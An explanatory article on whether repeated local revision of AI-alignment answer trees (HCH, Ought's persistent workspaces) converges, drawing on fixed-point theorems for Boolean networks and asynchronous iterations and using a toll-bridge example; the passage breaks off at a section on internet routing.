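# When repeated local revision of an answer tree converges to a consistent result

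## What is an answer tree, and how is it revised locally?

An answer tree consists of a hard question, the smaller questions that would help to answer it, the still smaller questions under those, and a current answer to each. Many people or language models write the answers, and each sees only one question, its working notes and the answers next to it. If every answer stays open to revision, changing one can put others out of date, and correcting those can mean the first has to change again. The revisions may stop once nobody wants to change any of the answers, though those answers may be wrong, or they may continue forever.

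Mathematicians and network engineers have studied similar processes since at least the 1970s, mostly for computers that exchange numbers or routes. The people who proposed answer trees asked whether the revisions converge but did not answer the question. Theorems from the earlier work apply to answer trees only where the people and models in them behave as the theorems assume, which they may well not do.

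### HCH and factored cognition

The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted a thought experiment in January 2016 and reposted it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and thought it was the best way he had to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment".

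The recursion ends if Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler questions. If he passes every question on unchanged, it continues forever and no work gets done, as the commenter Vaniver pointed out under the post. Another commenter asked what a limited version could achieve with ten levels of people who each have one day and ten queries, which makes about 1.1 billion days of work. Christiano estimated that it could do roughly what it takes to get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people are less optimistic. He also acknowledged that HCH can have more than one solution when questions lead back to themselves.

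Ought, a non-profit research group, turned the thought experiment into a research project. *Factored Cognition* starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. It then gives that person up to 100 assistants, each a fast copy of the person with the same 15 minutes, and each assistant gets 100 more. Ought uses "factored cognition" for any mechanism that breaks reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. It pursued the idea because, if people record their thinking as small explicit steps, machine learning can imitate those steps, and a system can then apply what it has learned repeatedly.

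Language models now work through trees like these. A prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) tells a model to write a plan of question nodes, list what each node depends on, and send each question to a second model that is not given the whole problem. Verified answers stay fixed. In *D²F-ReAG* (2026), a system for questions that take several look-ups, the model solves sub-questions in order. Once it rates the reasoning behind an answer as reliable, it rewrites the related sub-questions to use that answer.

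### Ought's persistent workspaces

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes ways of combining short pieces of human work, from a single worker, to a line of workers who leave notes for one another, to a tree of workers who ask each other sub-questions. In the tree, each worker has a workspace with a question, a body that holds the sub-questions and their answers, and a reply. For example, a worker who must multiply 351 by 5,019 can ask for 300 times 5,019 as a sub-question and then combine the pieces. When the worker sends the reply, the workspace closes and the answer is fixed, which is a problem if it is wrong.

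Ought objects that this arrangement demands too much of each worker. A mistake at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and a mistake in the middle can do the same if the people who use the result are careless. Delegating most of the task doesn't remove the burden, because splitting the question badly is also a mistake. Letting workers edit a workspace in small steps helps until they send the reply. After that, everything in the reply is, in Ought's words, "set in stone".

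Persistence removes that cut-off by keeping every workspace, or node, open after its first reply. The root question starts with a null answer, which is an empty placeholder. The system then shows one node to an overseer, the person or model that edits it, and the overseer makes a small improvement or passes. Adding a sub-question creates a child node. If the overseer changes the node's reply, the system sends the new reply to the parent node and marks the parent as stale, meaning that it needs another look. If the overseer rewords a sub-question, the system sends the new wording to the child and marks the child as stale. The system then picks another node, and the process has no set end.

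A stale marker moves only one step at a time. If the parent's overseer reads the new reply and finds that the parent's own answer still stands, it may pass, and the change goes no further. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents' memory, suggests that this restraint is useful. It tested language models that store conclusions and reuse them later. After a fact was corrected, the models answered later questions with an accuracy of 0.907 if an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 0.996 if it was removed. Yet only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact were wrong afterwards. For example, a conclusion that needs "A or B" survives the loss of A if B still holds.

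Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, use finer markers than Ought's. Suppose an assistant notes that its user is free on Friday afternoon and concludes that a 3 p.m. review is feasible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The flight doesn't directly contradict the note about the review, but it removes that note's support. Their system, StateGraph, can label such a note as stale, uncertain or in need of recomputation, and leaves it unchanged if it still has independent support. In both of these projects, repairs run from a corrected premise to the conclusions that depend on it. In Ought's tree, changes travel up as answers and down as questions, so a change at one node can lead to that same node being marked stale.

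Ought left several problems open. It had only a guess at how to divide a budget of work over nodes that never close. It also noted that more edits mean more chances for one to go badly wrong, and suspected that persistence might help with this, but couldn't say how. The most pressing problem was how to choose which node to edit next. An overseer who sees only one node can't make that choice, so an algorithm has to, and Ought expected the choice to affect efficiency a good deal. It suggested that looping over all the nodes repeatedly may be enough for eventual convergence to high-quality answers, but gave no argument for this. The conjecture doesn't separate the claim that the revisions converge from the claim that they converge on something good.

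### Should the town build a toll bridge?

A small invented case shows the mechanism at work. A town wants to know whether to build a toll bridge. The overseer at the root asks one sub-question: what toll would pay for the bridge? The overseer at the toll node asks two: what would the bridge cost per day, and how many cars would cross at a toll of $5? The $5 is a first guess. The overseer at the traffic node asks how long drivers would wait if 12,000 cars crossed, which is again a guess. Each overseer follows a simple rule, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy:

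- Cost: $16,000 a day, loan and upkeep together.
- Delay: one minute for every 1,000 cars.
- Traffic: 12,000 cars a day, less 1,000 for every dollar of toll and 250 for every minute of delay.
- Toll: the daily cost divided by the number of cars.
- Root: build if a toll of $3 or less pays for the bridge.

One round of edits, from the bottom of the tree to the top, goes like this.

| Node | What the overseer sees | New answer | Nodes that become stale |
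|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | only the question | $16,000 a day | toll |
| Delay | 12,000 cars cross | 12 minutes | traffic |
| Traffic | toll of $5, delay of 12 minutes | 4,000 cars | toll, delay |
| Toll | cost of $16,000, 4,000 cars | $4 | root, traffic |
| Root | toll of $4 | do not build | none |

The round ends with an answer at the root, but two nodes below it are stale. The 12-minute delay assumes 12,000 cars, which is no longer the expected traffic, and the traffic figure assumes a $5 toll, although the toll is now $4. A second round gives a delay of 4 minutes, 7,000 cars and a toll of $2.29, and the answer at the root changes to "build". By the fourth round, the rounded figures are 8,000 cars, 8 minutes and $2, and every overseer passes.

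The revisions take several rounds because traffic and the toll depend on each other, as do traffic and delay. Each pair forms a feedback loop, a chain of dependence that leads from an answer back to itself. The questions still form a tree, but loops arise because the wording of a sub-question carries one figure down and the reply carries another up. Transport planners have the same problem, since the travel times they put into a forecast of trips should match the travel times that come out. *Solving the Sequential Travel Forecasting Procedure with Feedback* describes tests of three ways to make them match in a 1,000-zone model used in Albany, New York. One fed the results straight back, and the other two averaged them first.

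### The same process as a formal model

In the theory of asynchronous iterations, many processors each keep recomputing one part of a shared result without waiting for the others. The basic model applies to answer trees almost unchanged. The version here follows *Asynchronous iterations in ultrametric spaces* (Gurney, 2017) but replaces processors with overseers, a step that Gurney's theorems do not cover by themselves.

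Number the nodes 1 to n, and let xᵢ stand for everything at node i: its answer, its notes and the wording of its sub-questions. The state of the tree is the whole list x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each node has an update rule Fᵢ, a function that takes what the overseer sees at node i and gives what the overseer writes there. A schedule has two parts. The set α(t) contains the nodes that overseers edit at time t. The number β(t, i, j) is the date of the version of node j that the overseer at node i uses at time t, which can be well in the past. Then:

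xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t−1), if i is not in α(t)

xᵢ(t) = Fᵢ( x₁(β(t,i,1)), …, xₙ(β(t,i,n)) ), if i is in α(t)

When a node is edited at step t, its new content is the output of its rule, applied to versions of its neighbours that may be outdated. All other nodes keep their content. In synchronous editing, the set α(t) of edited nodes contains every node, and each rule uses the versions from step t−1. Ought's loop edits one node at a time, in turn, using current versions. In the general case, asynchronous editing, overseers may work in any order and from old copies.

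No convergence result can hold for every schedule, because a schedule might never visit some node. The usual remedy is a fairness condition. Gurney requires that information never travels backwards in time, that every node updates infinitely often, and that each old value is used only finitely often. (*Self-stabilizing Numerical Iterative Computation* (2009) uses the word "fair" for the second condition alone.) The third condition prevents an overseer from forever basing its answer on a toll that the toll node discarded long ago. Real trees get a finite number of edits, and for them *Dynamic asynchronous iterations* (Daggitt and Griffin, 2020) offers a finite counterpart, the pseudocycle, which is a period in which each node first stops using anything older than the start of the period and then updates at least once.

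Ought's loop has the advantage of being fair in Gurney's sense, but fairness only guarantees that no node stays neglected. Editing only stale nodes would give the same result if each overseer were a fixed function, because a second look at an unchanged page would produce the same page. But someone who left a page alone on Monday may see an improvement on Tuesday, and two workers may edit the same page differently. Applying the model to overseers therefore requires either assuming this variation away or adding randomness to the update rules.

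The fixed list of nodes also fits answer trees poorly, because overseers keep adding sub-questions. Daggitt and Griffin extend the model to systems whose participants can join and leave. A new participant starts in a set initial state, much as a new node starts with a null answer. They also found a flaw in the common shortcut of treating a changing system as a series of unchanging ones, which cannot account for a message still in transit when its sender leaves. Similarly, a parent in an answer tree may still rely on the reply to a deleted sub-question. Their model still assumes finitely many participants overall. If overseers never run out of sub-questions to add, the tree grows without end and may never reach a resting state.

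### What it means to settle

A fixed point is a state that no overseer would change, so xᵢ = Fᵢ(x) at every node and, in Ought's terms, everybody passes. A limit cycle is a sequence of states that repeats forever. With finitely many possible states, fixed rules and synchronous editing, the process must reach one or the other, because some state must eventually recur and the same steps then follow again. *Attractors are less stable than their basins*, a study of gene networks, notes this for its own models. It also holds for answer trees whose pages have limited length, but they have so many possible states that the guarantee gives no useful limit on how long this takes. If the order of updates is random, the system may instead reach what *HHIP’s Dynamic Role in Epithelial Wound Healing Reveals a Potential Mechanism* calls a complex attractor, a set of states that it keeps visiting indefinitely.

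An attractor is a fixed point, cycle or set of states that draws in nearby states. The toll-bridge rules have a second fixed point that isn't an attractor, with 1,600 cars, a delay of 1.6 minutes and a toll of $10. Every overseer would pass there. But if the rounds start from 1,700 cars and the matching toll of $9.41, traffic climbs each round until it reaches the attractor, with 8,000 cars and a $2 toll.

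Whether editing stops is therefore a separate question from whether it can stop in only one state. The toll-bridge tree has two resting states with opposite advice for the town, and the council could not learn which advice it will get from a proof that the edits always die out. Some update rules guarantee both properties, most notably contractions, which bring any two states closer by at least a fixed factor.

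The answers in a tree can be consistent locally or globally. Abramsky (2020), in *Contextuality*, a paper on the logic of quantum physics, defines both for data gathered in separate contexts. The data are locally consistent if any two contexts agree about whatever they share, and globally consistent if one description fits every context at once. He illustrates the difference with the Penrose tribar, a drawing of a triangular solid in which each corner looks buildable but the whole is impossible. In an answer tree, each context is the small region that one overseer sees. Neighbouring answers may fit each other even though the answers cannot all be true together. Suppose the tree states that at least 7,000 cars cross the bridge each day, that the toll is $3, and that the bridge takes in less than $20,000 a day. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot, and if they are in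 different branches there may be no overseer who sees all three. Ought similarly worried that everyone might act sensibly on what they see while the whole goes wrong unnoticed.

A fixed point need not even be locally consistent. An overseer passes when they can't think of an improvement, and they may have missed a contradiction or not know how to fix one they noticed.

Finally, correctness depends on the world outside the tree. Suppose that each dollar of toll actually drives away 2,000 cars, but the overseers assume it drives away 1,000. They still settle on a toll of $2, and all their answers agree. The town builds its bridge, and 6,400 cars a day cross it, bringing in $12,800 against a daily cost of $16,000.

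## Why does revision settle when answers depend only on the answers below them?

The toll-bridge tree has feedback loops, such as the one between traffic and the toll. In a finite tree without such loops, revision always settles, and only one final state is possible. François Robert proved this in 1980 for networks of on-off switches. His proof carries over to answer trees if each overseer always gives the same answer for the same inputs, which people and language models often don't do.

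### Robert's theorem

In a Boolean network, each node is either on or off, and a fixed rule sets it from the states of other nodes. Robert showed that such a network has exactly one fixed point if no chain of dependence leads from a node back to itself. Richard (2013), in *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks*, adds that every path of single-node updates leads to that point. *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network* (Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas, 2020) recounts Robert's further result that a network of n nodes gets there in at most n synchronous rounds, or in a single pass if the nodes are updated in the right order.

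Answers to real questions can take more than two values. The theorem extends easily to nodes with more than two values, and to any schedule that keeps updating every node, according to *Boolean automata isolated cycles and tangential double-cycles dynamics* (Demongeot, Melliti and colleagues, 2022).

The proof works upward from the leaves. A node is on level 1 if its answer depends on no other answer, and every other node is one level above the highest node it depends on. In a finite tree without loops, every node has a level.

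- A node on level 1 reaches its final answer at its first edit, because its rule has nothing to read that could change. Every later edit gives the same answer.
- Suppose that all nodes up to level k have their final answers. A node on level k+1 reads only those nodes. On a fair schedule, its overseer eventually stops using older copies of them and then edits the node again. That edit gives the final answer, since the same inputs always produce the same output.

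The rules determine the answers on level 1, which determine those on level 2, and so on up to the root. Final answers therefore spread upward one level at a time. There can be only one fixed point, and the starting answers make no difference to it.

If each sweep edits every node once using current copies, it completes at least one more level, so a tree with L levels needs at most L sweeps. If overseers work from old copies, the tree needs at most L pseudocycles, as Daggitt and Griffin define them.

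Revising nodes in dependency order, where each node comes after everything it depends on, settles the answers in one sweep. Aracena and colleagues point out that, without loops, this order depends only on the links between nodes, not on the update rules. This partly solves Ought's problem of choosing the next node to edit, because a program can work out the order from the links without understanding any of the answers. With loops, the links may not be enough. Aracena and colleagues give a three-node example in which the order 1, 2, 3 always reaches the fixed point under one set of rules. Under another set with the same links, that order can fail, while 1, 3, 2 works.

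Ought was therefore right that looping over all the nodes is enough for convergence in trees that meet Robert's conditions. The theorem doesn't support Ought's hope for high-quality answers, because it also holds when overseers follow foolish rules.

### One corrected figure in the bridge tree

The bridge tree no longer has loops if the overseers can't reword their questions. Suppose the wording stays as it was when the tree settled, so the traffic question is about a $2 toll and the delay question is about 8,000 cars. The overseer at the cost node then discovers that the estimate left out toll collection, which costs $6,400 a day.

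| Node | Level | Answers it reads | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | none | $16,000 a day | $22,400 a day |
| Delay | 1 | none | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Traffic | 2 | delay | 8,000 cars | 8,000 cars |
| Toll | 3 | cost, traffic | $2 | $2.80 |
| Root | 4 | toll | build | build |

The correction changes the toll, and the overseer at the root looks at the new toll and passes. Nobody needs to revisit traffic or delay.

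The order of editing matters more if all five answers start out wrong. The overseers need five edits if they work from the bottom up. If they loop from the root down, they need four sweeps, or 20 edits, because the first sweep fixes only cost and delay and each later sweep fixes one more answer.

### What a correction costs

In a pure tree, each node has one parent. A change at a leaf can travel only along the path to the root, so it triggers at most one edit per level.

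Corrections can require far more edits when nodes share a sub-answer. Suppose that two overseers use the answer to the same question and a third combines their results, so that the four nodes form a diamond. Now suppose that ten diamonds are stacked, with the top of each serving as the bottom of the next, and the answer at the very bottom is corrected. If every change immediately travels up every route, the top of the first diamond gets two edits, one from each side. Each of those can cause two edits at the top of the second diamond, and so on. The last node gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 edits, one for each path that leads to it, and the nodes above the corrected answer get 4,092 in total. Only the last edit at each node is useful, because the earlier ones rely on outdated answers. Revising in dependency order takes only 30 edits, because each node is revised only after its inputs are final.

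Dercuano's *Incremental recomputation*, a set of programming notes, gives a more extreme example, in which a program recomputes a shared node every time another node needs its value. On one graph this would take 4 + 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ calls, or about 10²⁹⁹⁵ years on the author's laptop. If the program first sorts the nodes into dependency order, its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

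Keeping answers unshared doesn't avoid the extra work. Ought's system creates a new node for each sub-question, so the ten diamonds would become a tree with 1,024 copies of the bottom question. Correcting one copy would not change the others.

Developers of program editors faced a similar problem. In *Incremental Context-Dependent Analysis for Language-Based Editors*, Reps, Teitelbaum and Demers store a program as a tree with values attached to its nodes and update these values after every change. One of their algorithms is asymptotically optimal in time. According to *Dynamically Bypassing Copy Rule Chains in Attribute Grammars*, many such algorithms follow dependency order, which keeps their work proportional to the number of values that change.

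Self-adjusting computation does the same for programs in general. Ought suspected that persistent nodes might provide a version of it, for example in a tree used for a conversation, where each new message changes the input and the system redoes only the parts that used what changed. *Efficient Parallel Self-Adjusting Computation* (Anderson, Blelloch and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method. The system runs a program once and records which steps read which values. When an input changes, the system queues the steps that read it and reruns the earliest first. If a rerun changes another value, the system adds the steps that read that value to the queue.

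These records don't always show a safe order. When step A runs again, it may write something that a later step B reads, even though it didn't the first time. If B has already rerun, it used outdated information. So the system also follows the order of the steps in the program. An answer tree has no program to follow, so its scheduler would have to update the order whenever an overseer adds a link.

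The savings vary widely. When someone adds one number to a list of n, a suitable sorting program should redo only about log n steps, but in other programs one changed input affects nearly everything. *An experimental analysis of self-adjusting computation* reports that propagating changes is often no faster than starting again, so it combines propagation with memoization (storing results for reuse).

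Acar, Blume and Donham (2011) proved in *A Consistent Semantics of Self-Adjusting Computation* that this combination gives the same result as running the program afresh. They tried to prove it by hand and failed, and their machine-checked proof takes 7,800 lines. The property they proved is called history independence in slides on *Adapton*, a related system, because the result depends on the current inputs and not on the changes that led to them. Robert's theorem gives answer trees the same property, but only under its own assumptions.

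### Overseers who vary or revise their own drafts

Anderson and colleagues require a program to give exactly the same output whenever it reruns on the same input. It may use random numbers only if it draws them in advance. Overseers aren't guaranteed to be this consistent. If they change 1% of answers on a second look, even when the answers below them haven't changed, a sweep over 500 settled nodes produces about five new answers. Those can make other answers stale, so revision never settles.

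Ought discusses caching as a way to save work, and it would also remove this variation. The system stores the response to each page and reuses it whenever the same page comes up. This turns the overseers into a fixed function, so Robert's theorem applies. However, the result then depends on which response the system happened to store first, and caching defeats the purpose of keeping nodes open.

Ought asks each overseer to slightly improve the current page, so the new answer depends on the old one. This gives every node a loop of length one, which violates Robert's condition. The overseers at a leaf might keep revising a paragraph forever, or stop at a text that depends on the first draft.

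A weaker result still holds if each node eventually stops changing once everything below it has stopped. The same induction from the leaves then shows that the whole tree stops. This covers overseers who change their minds, provided they do so only finitely often. But the tree may now stop in many different states, and there is no limit on the number of sweeps it takes.

### Questions without a bottom

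The proof needs a lowest level to start from. Dependence is well-founded if no chain of questions, each depending on the next, goes on forever. This rules out both circular chains and chains that keep descending to new questions.

A question that leads back to itself can produce either a loop or an endless chain. Suppose whether the town should build its bridge depends on whether the next town will build one, which depends in turn on what the first town does. If the system links the repeated question to its existing node, the dependencies form a loop, but if it opens a new node each time, the tree grows downward forever. Acar and colleagues avoid a similar difficulty by requiring that the stored values a program can reach contain no cycles.

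A limited budget can ensure that every chain of sub-questions ends. In Ought's recursive scheme, an overseer who asks a sub-question gives it part of a fixed number of calls, and each call uses up at least one. For persistent nodes, Ought guessed that a new sub-question should start with a small share, which its parent can increase later. The tree stays finite if the total budget is fixed, but may grow without end if somebody keeps adding to it. The budget can also run out before the tree settles, so the tree may still contain stale nodes, or leaves where an overseer had to guess because no calls were left.

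Revision can still settle when links form a circle, provided that the links in the circle never all matter at the same time. For example, the bridge's opening hours might depend on the ferry timetable only in summer, while the timetable depends on the opening hours only in winter. Shih and Dong proved in 2005 that a Boolean network of this kind has exactly one fixed point, and Richard gives a simpler proof. Editing one randomly chosen node at a time eventually reaches that fixed point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that every fair schedule will.

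### When overseers reword questions

Rewording a question can change the questions below it, but this doesn't necessarily create a loop. If we treat each question's wording and its reply as separate items, and wordings depend only on the wordings above them, changes pass down through the wordings and back up through the replies without returning to the item where they started. A sub-question can also quote the reply to an earlier sub-question, as long as that reply doesn't depend on the later sub-question. Robert's theorem still applies, though the wordings add levels and so may add sweeps.

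A loop arises when a reply changes a question it depends on. In the corrected bridge tree, the toll is $2.80, but the traffic question is still worded for a $2 toll. If the overseers may reword their questions again, the next round gives 7,200 cars and a toll of $3.11, and the root answer changes to "do not build". The figures eventually settle at about 7,060 cars and $3.17. Freezing the wording guaranteed a single result, but that result was the wrong advice by the overseers' own rules.

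A loop needn't make the whole tree unpredictable. In any tree, overseers can group each loop, and any loops that overlap it, into one block, so that the blocks depend on one another without loops. For example, toll, traffic and delay can form one block, with cost below it and the root above. If every block settles on one result for given inputs, whatever its starting answers and on any fair schedule, then the whole tree does too, by Robert's argument. How a block behaves depends on the kind of feedback inside it.

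### Links between branches

Ought's tree passes changes only between parents and children. A critic questioned whether this is enough in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a post about Christiano's plan to build capable AI from many short pieces of work. The critic gave the example of searching through possible moves in a game, where each worker decides which positions to pass to its children and what to report to its parent. This works if the branches are unrelated. But workers may learn something from one line of play that applies to another, and the critic thought horizontal links between branches would then be necessary.

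A defender of the plan replied that such links matter only for efficiency. A worker who needs a result from another branch can run that whole branch again as a sub-question. The copy sits below the node that uses it, so a one-way link creates no loop and Robert's theorem still applies. Copying the branch also keeps the workers' task clear. Ought wants each worker to return whatever most helps the one who asked, and notes that this aim becomes less clear if edits can affect distant parts of the tree without going through the parent.

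The extra work can be large. Suppose ten branches each need one day of new work and each builds on all the earlier ones. With horizontal links, the total is ten days. If each branch must instead rerun the earlier ones, which in turn rerun those before them, the second takes two days, the third four and the tenth 512, for a total of 1,023 days.

The defender accepted the inefficiency because nobody would run the whole tree. The plan is to train a neural network to imitate the tree, and at any moment in training only a few nodes are active while the network replaces the rest. A persistent tree can't avoid the inefficiency this way, because all its nodes stay open and every copy needs its own edits. Corrections to the original branch also don't carry over to the copies.

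Rerunning also fails when two branches depend on each other's results. The first would have to rerun the second, which would have to rerun the first, without end, unless the system cuts off the chain and accepts a guess. When links run only one way, caching brings the running time back down. If a copy asks exactly the same questions as the original, the system can reuse the stored responses, and the ten branches take ten days again. The stored responses then serve as horizontal links, and they create no loop as long as each branch uses only responses from branches that finished before it.

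## Which feedback loops cause oscillation, and which give several stable outcomes?

In some feedback loops, changing an answer creates a reason to undo the change, so revision may go on forever. Other loops reinforce the change, and there may be several states in which revision can stop. Mathematicians have proved when each outcome is possible in networks of yes-or-no answers. Like Robert's theorem, their results assume consistent overseers.

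### Two loops in the bridge tree

Suppose the overseers in the bridge tree answer three yes-or-no questions instead of writing figures: is traffic heavy, is the delay long, and is the toll high? A link is positive if a yes at one end favours a yes at the other, and negative if it favours a no. A loop is negative if it contains an odd number of negative links, and positive otherwise.

Traffic and delay form a negative loop. Heavy traffic leads to a long delay (a positive link), and a long delay leads to light traffic (a negative link). The two answers have four possible combinations, and in each combination one overseer has an answer to change.

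| Traffic | Delay | Next edit |
|---|---|---|
| heavy | short | heavy traffic means a long delay, so the delay becomes long |
| heavy | long | a long delay means light traffic, so traffic becomes light |
| light | long | light traffic means a short delay, so the delay becomes short |
| light | short | a short delay means heavy traffic, so traffic becomes heavy |

The last edit brings back the first state, so the loop runs through the four states forever and has no fixed point. Simultaneous editing gives the same cycle, because only one overseer has anything to change at each step. Demongeot and colleagues explain that when overseers edit one node at a time, a negative loop of n yes-or-no nodes has a single attractor, a cycle of 2n states.

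The same loop settled when the overseers answered with numbers, because 8,000 cars and a delay of 8 minutes are consistent with each other. Yes-or-no answers have no intermediate value to settle on. A negative loop can therefore oscillate but does not always do so, and with numerical answers the outcome depends largely on how strongly each answer changes in response to the other.

Traffic and the toll form a positive loop. Light traffic means a high toll and a high toll means light traffic, so both links are negative and their product is positive. This loop has two fixed points: heavy traffic with a low toll, and light traffic with a high toll. Suppose the tree starts with heavy traffic and a high toll, which are inconsistent. If the traffic overseer edits first, traffic becomes light, every overseer then passes, and the root's answer is not to build the bridge. If the toll overseer edits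 first, the toll becomes low and the root's answer is to build it. The order of editing determines the recommendation, but neither overseer can see this, even though both follow their rules correctly.

### Editing in turn and editing all at once

Simultaneous edits can stop a positive loop from settling. If the answers start as heavy traffic and a high toll, and each overseer reads the other's old answer, the edits produce light traffic and a low toll. The next pair of edits restores heavy traffic and a high toll, and the cycle repeats forever. A system makes simultaneous edits like these when it sends all its stale questions to a language model in one batch.

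Longer loops have many more cycles. By Demongeot and colleagues' formula, a positive loop of ten nodes has 106 limit cycles and only two fixed points under simultaneous editing. Each of its 1,024 states is either a fixed point or part of a limit cycle, so the loop never settles unless it starts at a fixed point.

Oscillation can also occur when nodes don't all update at the same time. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) shows that if each player in a game always has exactly one best reply to the others, and the game has two or more states in which no player would change, then some asynchronous schedule makes play oscillate forever. The same holds for other systems whose update rules don't depend on a node's own past. *Stateless Computation* (2016) extends the result to schedules that limit how long any node goes without updating, where the limit grows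 in proportion to the number of nodes. These theorems don't cover overseers who build on their own earlier drafts, but those overseers' trees may still fail to settle.

When overseers edit one node at a time from current copies, the traffic and toll loop settles after a single edit. A three-node loop may not. Suppose the toll overseer now looks at revenue instead of traffic, and the revenue overseer calls revenue good whenever traffic is heavy. The loop is still positive. The loop starts with light traffic, poor revenue and a low toll, and the system repeatedly visits traffic, then the toll, then revenue.

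| Edit | Node | What the overseer sees | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic | low toll | heavy |
| 2 | Toll | poor revenue | high |
| 3 | Revenue | heavy traffic | good |
| 4 | Traffic | high toll | light |
| 5 | Toll | good revenue | low |
| 6 | Revenue | light traffic | poor |

After six edits the tree is back where it started, which is a counterexample to Ought's conjecture about looping over all the nodes. Visiting traffic, then revenue, then the toll would have made the loop converge in one sweep.

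Choosing the next node at random also leads to a fixed point if the network has no negative loops. Richard proved that every state of such a network can reach a fixed point through some series of single edits, so random choices will eventually find one, though it may not be the one the designer wants. *Asynchronous simulation of Boolean networks by monotone Boolean networks* (Melliti, Regnault and colleagues, 2016) studies networks in which turning an input from no to yes never turns an output from yes to no. With well-chosen edits, a network of n such nodes can always reach some fixed point in at most n steps. But reaching a particular fixed point can take at least 2 to the power n/2 steps, which is over a billion for 60 nodes.

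Simultaneous editing can also make a tree look settled when it isn't. The flipping pair of traffic and toll returns to the same state after every second step, so a system that checks only then would find no change. *Creation of fixed points in block-parallel Boolean automata networks* (Perrot, Sené and Tapin, 2025) examines schedules that edit several groups of nodes in parallel and take the nodes within each group in turn. On a simple positive loop, some of these schedules create exponentially many new fixed points, where the state is the same after each full round even though answers change during the round. A safer test is to show every overseer the current state and see whether they all pass.

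### Aracena's theorems

The biologist René Thomas conjectured in 1981 that a system needs a positive loop to have several stable states and a negative loop to keep oscillating. He was studying how genes switch one another on and off. Two theorems about fixed points in yes-or-no networks follow from the work of Aracena (2008), in *Maximum Number of Fixed Points in Regulatory Boolean Networks*:

- A network without positive loops has at most one fixed point.
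- A network without negative loops has at least one fixed point.

*Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks* (Richard, 2016) gives a short proof that a network with two fixed points must contain a positive loop. At least one node's answer differs between the two fixed points. Its rule is the same in both, so at least one of its inputs must also differ, in the same direction if the link is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The same argument applies to that input, and because the network is finite, tracing the differences backwards eventually leads round a loop. Each negative link on the loop reverses the direction of the change, and the direction must match the original after a full circuit. The number of negative links is therefore even, which makes the loop positive.

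The theorem about negative loops also has a simple explanation. If a block of nodes that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly, has no negative loop, a designer can reword its questions so that every link is positive. For example, a question could ask whether the toll is low instead of whether it is high. If every answer then starts at no and overseers edit from current copies, a yes can only encourage more yeses, so no overseer ever turns one back into a no. Each answer therefore changes at most once, and the editing ends with every node passing.

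A tree without loops meets both conditions, so it has exactly one fixed point. This agrees with Robert's theorem, and Robert also proved that revision reaches that point.

Aracena's result also limits the number of stable outcomes. If removing k nodes would break every positive loop, the network has at most 2ᵏ fixed points. Once those k answers are fixed, the rest of the network has no positive loop and can settle in at most one way. A tree with thousands of nodes can therefore have at most eight stable outcomes if every positive loop passes through at least one of three particular nodes.

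The bridge tree contains a positive and a negative loop that meet at the traffic node. If traffic is heavy only when the toll is low and the delay is short, the only fixed point has light traffic, a short delay and a high toll, and the root answer is not to build the bridge. If a low toll or a short delay is enough for heavy traffic, the only fixed point has heavy traffic, a long delay and a low toll, and the root answer is to build it. Demongeot and colleagues report that two loops of opposite sign that meet at one node always have exactly one fixed point. Richard reports that with at least two loops of each sign, there can be zero, one or two fixed points, even when a single node lies on all the loops.

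To apply the theorems to overseers, we need to know the sign of each link, but some links have no fixed sign. Heavy traffic favors a low toll if the town only wants to recover its costs, but a high toll if the bridge is jammed. An overseer who weighs both may raise or lower the toll, depending on the other answers on the page. Such a link counts as both positive and negative, as does every loop that runs through it, so neither theorem rules anything out.

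### Truth maintenance

Programmers found the same two patterns in systems that track beliefs. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each belief and labels the belief "in" if the system currently holds it and "out" if not. A reason can require some beliefs to be in, which creates positive links, and others to be out, which creates negative links.

A belief can have its own absence as its only reason. For example, if drivers don't expect the bridge to be quiet, they stay away and it is quiet. When the belief that the bridge will be quiet is out (not accepted), its reason holds and it should be in (accepted), but once it is in, its reason fails and it should be out. Neither label is right, so a program that keeps relabelling the belief never finishes. This is a negative loop with one node. By contrast, two beliefs that each rest on the absence of the other form a positive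 loop, which has two stable outcomes because either belief can be in while the other is out.

Doyle's system also requires that the reasons for a belief not lead in a circle. A fixed point in an answer tree need not meet this requirement. Suppose shops will open near the bridge because the bridge will be busy, and the bridge will be busy because shops will open. Two overseers who read only each other's answers could settle on yes to both. Doyle's system would label both beliefs "out" unless at least one had an independent reason.

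Some negative loops are harmless because changes can't get all the way round them. *On the Boolean Network Theory of Datalog¬* (2025) applies a theorem about such loops to logic programs, which consist of if-then rules much like Doyle's reasons. The theorem covers networks in which a node is yes only if all its conditions hold. Suppose one node in a negative loop has a positive link to a second node in the loop and a negative link to a third, in addition to the loop's own links. If the first node is no, the second must be no, and if the first is yes, the third must be no. Either way, one node is held at no, which blocks the loop. If every negative loop contains a node with two such extra links, the network has at least one fixed point.

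### Internet routing

The internet consists of separately run networks that share their routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each operator ranks the possible routes to a destination and uses the best one that its neighbours currently offer. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) models this as a search for a state in which no operator would switch routes. Like overseers, operators choose by their own rules and see only what their neighbours send.

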